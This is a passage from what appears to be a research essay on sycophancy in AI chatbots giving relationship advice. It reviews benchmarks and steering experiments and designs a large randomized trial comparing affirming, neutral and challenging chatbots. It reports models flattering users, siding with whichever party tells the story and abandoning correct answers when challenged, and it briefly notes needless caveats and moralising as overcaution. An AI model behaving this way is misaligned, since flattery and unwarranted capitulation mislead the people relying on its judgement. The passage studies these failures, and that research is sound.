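Lee gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If a is the share of questions the model got right at first, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then:

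change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a was 0.66, so the change was 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. The change is positive whenever a is below c / (c + k), here 76%. A model that is already right nearly every time has little to gain from reconsidering. A model that hears only one side of a quarrel is probably right less often, so it has more to lose by refusing to reconsider.

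Lee also used a steering vector to try to stop the model from abandoning right answers. At one setting, the rate of abandonment fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. In the threshold model's terms, he had moved the threshold for changing an answer without changing the gap.

In that test the model could not reason before answering. When it can, the two tendencies seem to be separate. Lee trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise upcoming corrections. When replies were cut short, the classifier also helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer, but it added nothing when the model replied in full. This offers some hope that developers could reduce sycophancy without losing self-correction in models that reason at length. It isn't proof, because Lee did not repeat the steering test on Qwen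 with full replies, and all his models were small.

He also found that, even on questions with an answer key, it was harder to tell when the model should stand firm than to make it do so. When he applied the steering only where a detector judged the model's first answer to be right, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, it would have risen by 6.9 points. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the detector picked the right one 81% of the time.

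All this counts against having a chatbot settle a quarrel in a word or two. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, also sided with both parties to a moral conflict less often. This evidence is weak, but it supports the same conclusion.

### Tests that catch both errors

Giving a model each side of the same dispute separately can reveal flattery without anyone having to decide who was right. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), who built the ELEPHANT benchmark, did this with forum posts in *Social Sycophancy*. In one pair of posts, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is writing. Across 11 models, this happened in 48%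 of cases.

A model that blamed both the child and the mother would be just as inconsistent, but the usual score counts only pairs in which the model clears both, so a model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used this score to test four current chatbots on 1,000 pairs, both in their public apps and through the programming interfaces researchers use. The apps were generally more sycophantic. DeepSeek was an exception, clearing both narrators in 43% of pairs in its app and 82.3% through its programming interface. Its app may judge conflicts better, or it may just blame people more readily, and the score can't show which.

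Even when both errors are counted, some pairs will give misleading results. The benchmark assumes that exactly one party was at fault, but in some quarrels both were, or neither. Models also often change their verdict when someone retells a conflict, as they did in about a quarter of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's cases, so part of the inconsistency may come from the wording rather than from siding with the narrator.

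Buchan's *dual-stance evaluation* applies the same idea to opinions and facts by testing the model with one user who holds a view and another who holds the opposite. Llama 3 agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better than films and mostly disagreed with users who preferred films, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books. An ordinary test would have counted its agreement as flattery. On factual questions, the second user is right, and other tests overlook the model's error when it disagrees with that user.

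The table shows how a model that always disagreed with the user, or always blamed them, would do on each kind of test.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Result for a model that always disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts whose authors were at fault | Clearing the author | Perfect |
| Statements of harmful intent | Endorsing the plan | Perfect |
| False sums that the user endorses | Agreeing | Perfect |
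| Two sides of a conflict, usual score | Clearing both narrators | Perfect |
| Two sides of a conflict, full score | Clearing both or blaming both | Fails every pair |
| Posts whose authors were not at fault | Blaming the author | Fails every post |
| Dual-stance questions with a factual answer | Agreeing with the false view or rejecting the true one | Fails half |
| Valid corrections from the user | Rejecting the correction | Fails every one |

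The four tests in the top half count only failures to disagree. Three are common tests of social sycophancy, and the fourth, which uses false sums, tests agreement with a factual error. Lee makes the same criticism of tests with factual questions, which mostly count the right answers a model abandons and seldom the wrong answers it corrects. Li and colleagues argue that evaluators should assess whether agreement was warranted instead of targeting agreement itself. A developer can start by including equal numbers of cases where the user is right and where the user is wrong, and reporting the error rate for each.

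### What developers ask for and what users complain about

The large developers warn against both errors in their written rules. In its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI says the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them or agree with them all the time. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, asks for tact that doesn't come at the expense of honesty. It also lists needless caveats and moralising when nobody has asked for it among the ways of being overcautious.

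Rules like these tell a model to disagree when it should, but training determines how sure it has to be first, so the measurements that developers publish matter more. Anthropic's finding that a quarter of Claude's relationship guidance was sycophantic is a useful baseline. But if a later model reduced that figure to 5%, nobody could call it an improvement without also knowing how often the model had started to criticise people who didn't deserve it.

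Users have complained that less flattering models are unpleasant. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it presented as less sycophantic. Many users protested that the new model was cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it soon said it was making GPT-5 warmer.

The complaints about GPT-5 are good evidence that people noticed a change and disliked it, but poor evidence that the model was contrarian. People who are content with a product rarely post about it, and some of those who protested had lost a chatbot they were attached to. Most importantly, the complaints were mainly about warmth. A model can be curt while agreeing with everything a user says, and it can also disagree kindly. If developers read these complaints as objections to disagreement, they may bring back the flattery when users only missed the friendliness.

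Measurements of deployed models are firmer evidence, but they are few and narrow. Opus 5 often ignored trustworthy sources on exam questions, and Haiku 4.5 leaned against confident users on debate topics when it could answer only yes or no. Neither result concerns personal advice. When Bhalla and Gligorić also ran their test on forum posts about personal conflicts, all six models, including Haiku, leaned towards whatever verdict the user's remark suggested.

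## The study that would answer the question

One large trial could mostly settle whether people benefit from an AI that challenges them. It would have to compare such an AI with a neutral one, distinguish users who deserved criticism from users who didn't, and follow both people in each quarrel for months. Nobody seems to have announced such a trial by October 2026, though a team may have registered one without publicising it. A new team could start from the plans Ibrahim and colleagues published for their three-week study.

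### Finding out who was in the wrong

The trial would recruit people who had quarrelled with a partner, relative or friend in the past week, but only if the other person also agreed to take part. Both would separately write down what happened before either talked to a chatbot.

Suppose Tom cancelled a weekend away with his girlfriend Ruth to help a friend move house. Tom writes that he told her as soon as he knew, but Ruth writes that he texted her an hour before their train. Tom's chatbot will receive only his version. A panel of five people reads both versions and rates how much he was in the wrong, without knowing which chatbot he will get. The panel is about as close as researchers can get to the informed and impartial judge in the definition of warranted disagreement.

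Each person should describe their own feelings before guessing at the other's. When Zhang and colleagues tried the reverse order in a pilot of ASIDE, their program for replaying arguments, some people wrote their own feelings in the section meant for their partner's. Thinking about the partner first could also soften people's feelings before they record how they felt during the fight.

Because the trial assigns chatbots at random, researchers can compare them fairly among users who were at fault, and separately among blameless users. But fault itself isn't randomly assigned, so if challenge helps users at fault more, the cause could be something that tends to go with being at fault, such as a short temper. Recruiting both people in a quarrel also leaves out quarrels in which the other person has stopped answering, and those may be the ones that people most want to discuss with a chatbot.

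### The five arms

| Arm | What Tom gets |
|---|---|
| Affirming | "I can see this was upsetting. You helped a friend who needed you, and you did nothing wrong." |
| Neutral | "I can see this was upsetting. You may feel your friend needed you more, and Ruth may feel she came second." |
| Challenging | "I don't think that was fair to Ruth. You had promised her the weekend." |
| Validation with challenge | "I can see this was upsetting. I don't think it was fair to Ruth, though. You had promised her the weekend." |
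| No AI | Tom describes the quarrel in writing for as long as the others chat |

The main comparison, chosen in advance, would be between the neutral chatbot and the one that validates Tom's feelings and then challenges him. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues planned to compare neutrality with any kind of challenge. The neutral chatbot in the three-week study also avoided validating language, so it would differ from a gentle challenger in both validation and criticism. In the proposed study, both chatbots would open with the same acknowledgement, and only the criticism would differ. Comparing the gentle challenge with the blunt one would then show the effect of the acknowledgement.

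People in the no-AI arm write about the quarrel so that any benefit of sitting down to think about it isn't mistaken for an effect of the AI. They should only describe the quarrel, because if they were asked to imagine a neutral observer, they would be doing Finkel and colleagues' exercise, which helped couples by itself.

Each chatbot keeps its stance whatever Tom did. This is artificial, but without it researchers couldn't measure the effects of undeserved criticism. They could add an arm in which the model decides whom to criticise, which would be closer to a real product. But if people in that arm fared badly, researchers couldn't tell whether criticism is unhelpful or the model had criticised the wrong people.

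The researchers would also need to check that users notice the difference. They could measure whether the affirming chatbot seems flattering with Yu and Rau's six-item scale of perceived sycophancy, which includes statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." They would have to ask separately whose side the chatbot took, because people may read a neutral reply as approval. In a pilot, they could try several strengths of challenge, much as Kirk and colleagues graded the warmth of their AI in five steps, and pick one that users notice but tolerate.

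### What to measure, and when

People can change their opinion of an adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, yet donations did not differ between the groups. Repair intention could similarly rise without changing behaviour.

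Self-reports can also miss a real change. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations reported confiding in it no more than other participants did, but the number of personal details in their messages grew faster.

Two weeks after the chats, researchers would ask both Tom and Ruth whether Tom had apologised, talked things over with Ruth or left her. They could also use a check from the economist Steven Levitt's study of people facing hard decisions. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change?*, he encouraged participants to name a friend or relative in advance, and surveyed that person two and six months later to verify what had happened.

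The study would measure its main outcomes at six months. Existing trials that vary how a chatbot treats people are much shorter. Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted four weeks, as did the 981-person experiment in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A survey taken straight after the chats could make the chatbot that is worse in the long run look better, just as the couples in Fletcher and colleagues' study at first underrated plain speaking.

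Before the study starts, researchers should name the harms they will count, so that nobody can explain them away afterwards. One would be an apology from a user the panel had found not at fault. Another would be a serious decline in mental health, counted person by person, as Luettgau and colleagues did, because averages can hide such cases. If 30 people in 1,000 got worse by a full standard deviation and the rest improved by 0.04 standard deviations, the average would still rise slightly.

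### When the two people disagree about the result

Six months later Tom might report that he and Ruth get on better, while Ruth reports the opposite. He may have counted "I'm sorry you were upset" as an apology when she did not. Or he may have started winning their arguments with points the chatbot gave him. Ruth could instead be happier because Tom now gives in every time, while he is miserable.

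Users and the people they quarrelled with may give different answers without either lying. Zhang and colleagues cite research on marital conflict in which partners' experiences of the same exchange overlapped little, yet they believed they understood each other. The trial should therefore report the two sets of answers separately. If users gained 0.3 standard deviations and the people they had quarrelled with lost 0.3, the combined average would be zero.

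The other person's report can also be misleading, because a controlling partner may report a great improvement after the user stops seeing friends. Researchers would have to compare that report with the user's own wellbeing and the panel's view of the original quarrel. They would also have to hide each person's answers from the other, or people would write only what they could safely let the other see.

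### When the couple breaks up

Some relationships ought to end, so a trial shouldn't count every break-up as a failure. In *Heads or Tails*, a large experiment, Levitt (2021) had people who were struggling with a decision toss a coin. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people whose toss came up for change were more likely to make a change, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss came up for leaving things as they were. The result pools different decisions, so it doesn't show that break-ups in particular made people happier, and it applies only to people who were already undecided.

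Break-ups also make the results harder to interpret, because people can't rate a relationship that has ended. If researchers averaged only the surviving couples, a chatbot that split up the unhappiest ones would appear to improve relationships even if no couple became happier. The main outcome should be something everyone can still rate, such as satisfaction with their close relationships as a whole. Those who left could also fill in the Decision Regret Scale, which *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists among the possible measures of how AI affects people.

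### How many people

The effects so far are small, so the trial has to be large. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if an effect of the stated size is real, the trial will detect it four times in five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a d of 0.2, n is 392. Halving the effect quadruples n, so n is 1,568 for a d of 0.1.

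Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study had 1,364 people in four arms, or about 341 in each if the arms were equal. By this formula, comparing two arms of that size gives a 74% chance of detecting a d of 0.2 and a 26% chance of detecting 0.1, though repeated ratings improve these odds somewhat. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per arm because 0.30 was the smallest effect they wanted to detect. That threshold is too high for this question, since the affirming chatbot's effect on social satisfaction was 0.20, the writing exercise improved marriages by about 0.15, and two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10.

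If the trial is to detect a d of 0.1 in its main comparison, the neutral and gentle arms need 1,568 people each. The other three need only 392 each, since comparing one of them with the large neutral arm would still detect a d of about 0.16. The total is 4,312 users. To have that many left if a fifth drop out, the researchers have to start with 5,390, each of whom brings a second person. Adjusting for how satisfied people were at the start would reduce the number needed by 36% if those scores correlate at 0.6 with the later ones.

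### Why deserved and undeserved criticism need more

To learn whether the effect of a challenge depends on fault, researchers have to estimate it twice, once among users in the wrong and once among blameless users, and subtract. If the groups are equal in size, each estimate rests on half the people and so has twice the variance. Subtracting one from the other adds the two variances, which makes four times the variance of the overall effect. If D is the difference between the two effects, each arm needs:

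n = 4 × 15.68 / D²

| Effect of challenge on users at fault | Effect on blameless users | Average effect | Difference (D) | People per arm to detect D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6,272 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1,568 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 392 |

The top row matches a well-known rule of thumb. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that detecting a difference half as large as the average effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect, because the extra variance and the smaller size each multiply the sample by four. Multiplying 392 by 16 gives 6,272. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, similarly warns that if a study needed 100 people to find an effect, testing whether some condition weakens that effect by 70% needs 800.

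The result in the bottom row is the easiest to detect and perhaps the most worrying. In that case, being challenged by the AI helps users who were at fault and equally harms those who weren't, so a trial that didn't account for fault would show no overall effect.

With 1,568 people per arm, the proposed trial could detect a D of 0.2, provided half its users are in the wrong. It would need 1,867 per arm if only 30% are in the wrong, and 4,356 if 10% are. Researchers would have to screen quarrels to balance the users who are in the wrong with those who aren't. If the panel misjudges 15% of the users in each of two equal groups, the measured difference shrinks to 70% of the true one and the trial needs about twice as many people.

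Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the affirming chatbot affected the main outcomes differently for people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. But with each arm of 341 people split in half, the study could reliably detect a difference in effect between the halves only if it was about d = 0.43 or larger, more than twice the study's effect on social satisfaction.

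### People who give up on a chatbot they dislike

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but dropout can undo this. Zhou and Fishbach (2016) found in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* that participants in online experiments often quit, and that dropout rates vary systematically between conditions.

Suppose the challenging chatbot has no effect on anyone. A fifth of users are easily hurt and would rate their relationships at 4.5 on average, while the rest would rate theirs at 5.5, so the true average is 5.3. In the neutral arm, a tenth of each group drops out and the average stays at 5.3. In the challenging arm, half of the easily hurt users leave, along with a tenth of the others. The average among those who remain is:

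(0.10 × 4.5 + 0.72 × 5.5) / 0.82 = 5.38

If the standard deviation is about 1, a chatbot that has no effect on relationships would appear to improve them by 0.08, which is most of the effect the trial is designed to find.

Similar dropout rates, like those in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, don't rule this out, because different kinds of people may leave each arm. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis by estimating the missing answers. Their method assumes that people who left resemble people who stayed and had given similar answers. That assumption fails if someone left because of a miserable evening that no survey recorded. Akbulut and colleagues analysed only people who completed all five days, which leaves out the 10% who started but didn't finish.

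The best remedy is to keep surveying people after they stop using the chatbot, and to analyse them in the arm they were assigned to. The study would therefore pay participants for completing surveys, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for completing chats. It would also count quitting as an outcome, because a chatbot that helps only the people who can tolerate it may help few people.

### Criticising people who don't deserve it

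In the trial, researchers would deliberately have a chatbot criticise some people who did nothing wrong, and they would be responsible for the effects. Commercial chatbots already approve of some users and blame others without good reason, and nobody asks those users for consent or checks on them afterwards. That partly defends the trial, but an ordinary chatbot doesn't find fault with every user regardless of the story, as this one would.

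To limit the harm, researchers should screen participants privately, without the other person seeing the answers, and exclude anyone who has a controlling or violent partner, severe depression, or delusional beliefs. The chatbot should criticise what Tom did, not what sort of person he is. A small pilot would also help. Akbulut and colleagues ran one with 119 people, noticed that the model was escalating the emotional tone of conversations, and rewrote its instructions before the main study.

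Luettgau and colleagues ran every reply through an automated filter and had the model write a new answer when the filter caught harmful advice. They estimate that without it, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The filter would catch a suggestion to stop taking medication but not undeserved criticism, because anyone who has read only Tom's side can't tell whether criticism is deserved.

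Deciding when to tell participants that the chatbot's stance was fixed beforehand is harder. Telling them right after the last chat would weaken the effect researchers want to follow for six months, but if researchers wait, someone who did nothing wrong may spend those months feeling guilty. A reasonable compromise is to say at the outset that some of the chatbots are set to agree and others to disagree, explain fully at the end of the six months, and immediately tell anyone who becomes distressed. Participants will then discount what the chatbot says a little, so the trial will probably understate the effects of a chatbot that users believe.

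Screening also excludes the people whom criticism might hurt most, so the trial can't show how it affects them. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues suggest that models could simulate users in studies that would be too risky for people, but warn that such simulations can oversimplify and misrepresent marginalised groups. Researchers could use a simulated user to learn what a chatbot would tell a woman with a controlling boyfriend, but they still wouldn't know what she would do next.

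### Cheaper ways to get part of the answer

When a developer gives an update to some users earlier than others, researchers can treat the delay as a *natural experiment*, in which circumstances do the assigning. They compare how much each group changed:

effect = (early group after − early group before) − (late group after − late group before)

If satisfaction rises from 5.60 to 5.70 in the early group and from 5.60 to 5.65 in the late group, the estimated effect of the update is 0.05. This estimate is convincing only if satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the update. That is plausible if the company picked the early users at random, but doubtful if they volunteered. An update also tends to change warmth, accuracy and length along with agreement, which makes the effect of agreement hard to isolate. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days would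 have been a poor test because users had it so briefly. The switch to GPT-5 would also have been a poor test, because paying customers could soon go back and so chose their own group.

Developers' usage data are large, which helps in studying rare harms. If a challenge from an AI raised the share of users who suffer some serious harm from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people per arm to detect the increase. Chat logs cover millions of conversations, and Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues point to work that paired such logs with repeated surveys of the same users. But outside researchers can seldom get the logs, and public collections come from people who chose to share their chats. Logs also contain only the user's side of their relationships, and they don't show what happens after someone takes offence and leaves.

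In a diary study, both partners could note every evening whether they had argued, whether either had asked an AI about it and how they were getting on. This would record apologies that people would have forgotten six months later. But people consult a chatbot on bad days, so the AI would tend to look harmful even if it helped.

### Which result would support which policy

The case for more challenge by default would be strong if both people reported better outcomes at six months with the gentle challenge than with the neutral reply, and if the challenge didn't drive many users away. The benefits would also have to outweigh the harm from mistaken challenges. The trial would supply the missing values of B, the benefit of a deserved criticism, and K, the harm of an undeserved one. If B were 0.20 and K were 0.05, a chatbot should challenge whenever the chance that the user is at fault is above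 0.05 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 20%. Researchers could then give chatbots only the users' accounts and compare their verdicts with the panel's, to measure how often a real chatbot would judge fault correctly.

Neutrality would be the better default if the affirming chatbot did worse than the neutral one and the challenges did no better. With 1,568 people per arm, an estimate of zero would rule out average effects larger than about 0.07 in either direction, and effects smaller than that are negligible for most purposes. Neutrality would also be the better default if B were 0.10 and K were 0.20, because the threshold would then be 67%, and a chatbot that has heard only one side of a quarrel will not often be that sure.

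Leaving the choice to users makes sense if the arms turn out about equally good for everyone involved, or if the people who want a challenge are the ones who benefit from it. To test the second possibility, researchers would ask everyone which kind of chatbot they want before assigning one at random. If only a fifth asked for a challenge, detecting a D of 0.2 between them and the rest would take 2,450 people per arm. The other person's report also matters, because users who prefer affirmation could be content with it while their partners, who had no say in the setting, grow unhappier.
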